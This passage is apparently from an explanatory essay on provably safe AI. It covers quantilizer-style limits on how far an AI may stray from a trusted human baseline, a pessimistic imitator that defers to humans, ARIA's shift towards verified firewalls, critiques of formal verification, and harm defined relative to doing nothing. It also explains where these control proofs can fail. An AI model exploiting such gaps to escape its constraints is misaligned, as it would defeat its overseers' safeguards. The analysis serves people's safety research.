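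Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. With a limit of 0.1, an AI could have almost a 10% chance of doing something the baseline never does, even if the baseline were a perfect copy of a trusted person. A finite limit on KL divergence at least rules out anything the baseline has zero probability of doing.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each output the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the person assigns to it. If one plausible model assigns zero probability to blocking the fire station, so does the imitator. Where the models differ, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the AI asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the set includes an accurate model of the person, the imitator never makes an output more likely than the person would. A quantilizer's limit would then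 apply to the real dispatcher and not just to the imitation. But nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and staying close to human behaviour may keep an AI from reaching its full ability.

### Where ARIA's programme stands

The UK programme built around Dalrymple and colleagues' framework has moved towards problems where chaos matters less. It dropped its plan for specialised models shortly before funding applications closed, a decision that David Dalrymple, then its director, discussed in an interview ARIA published in November 2025. He had already expected to fund none of the applicants. His leading idea for demonstrating the programme's tools was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

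According to Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its first application is cybersecurity. An earlier American programme showed that this can work when its verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

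ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress, not because of chaos. Even so, a long-lasting proof is much easier to write for a firewall than for a delivery van. The specification can define which messages may pass, and a proof can cover every possible message without forecasting the weather. The proof would not cover what people do after they receive a message or fail to receive one.

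The programme also aims to improve scientific models, including those of weather and climate. Ammann suggests that in these fields researchers may need to verify consistency instead of correctness. A consistent climate model might conserve energy and contain no contradictions but still give the wrong odds of a flood. Any safety proof that relied on those odds would be wrong too.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it is no substitute for work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals requiring proofs about human biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may greatly speed up that progress, but better proof methods alone would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends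 on facts about human cells that researchers have to learn from data.

Another critic, Andrew Dickson, objects that most advocates expect proofs to guarantee a 0% failure rate in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that specifications can include probabilities of harm, so the framework does not depend on such a guarantee. This is correct, but those probabilities are only as accurate as the world model. Ammann argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, safety will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

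### Harm compared with doing nothing

Under chaos, the meaning of Ammann's limit on harm relative to doing nothing depends on whether it compares histories or probabilities.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the van's departure leads to a storm that kills someone in forty years, and leaving the van in the depot would have prevented that death. By this definition, the departure harms that person. But leaving the van in the depot would almost certainly harm someone else, so no choice could satisfy a strict ban on harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the definition as only a starting point.

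A comparison of probabilities is more useful, and it can be correct even when the model is wrong. Suppose the model puts the chance of a fatal storm in some future year at 1%, but the true chance is 3%. A proof that the chance is below 2% would be wrong. But if the delivery doesn't change the chance, a proof that it adds less than 0.01 percentage points would still be right, because the model makes the same error with and without the delivery, and the errors cancel out.

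The error cancels only if the verifier treats it as the same for both options. Suppose the model gives a range of 1% to 3%. If the same unknown figure applies with or without the delivery, the difference is zero. If the figure could differ between the options, the delivery might add as much as two percentage points, and the proof would fail.

A model that leaves out the van's effect on the air cannot settle which of these is right. It would give a difference of zero even if the true odds had changed, just as the AI weather models give identical forecasts for 9:00 and 9:02. The firm would need separate evidence that a small disturbance eventually stops affecting the odds of different weather, and that it causes no permanent change before then. Simulations and the theory of mixing provide good evidence for the first claim. Nobody has comparable evidence about how a delivery affects who is born,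 who governs or which technologies people invent.
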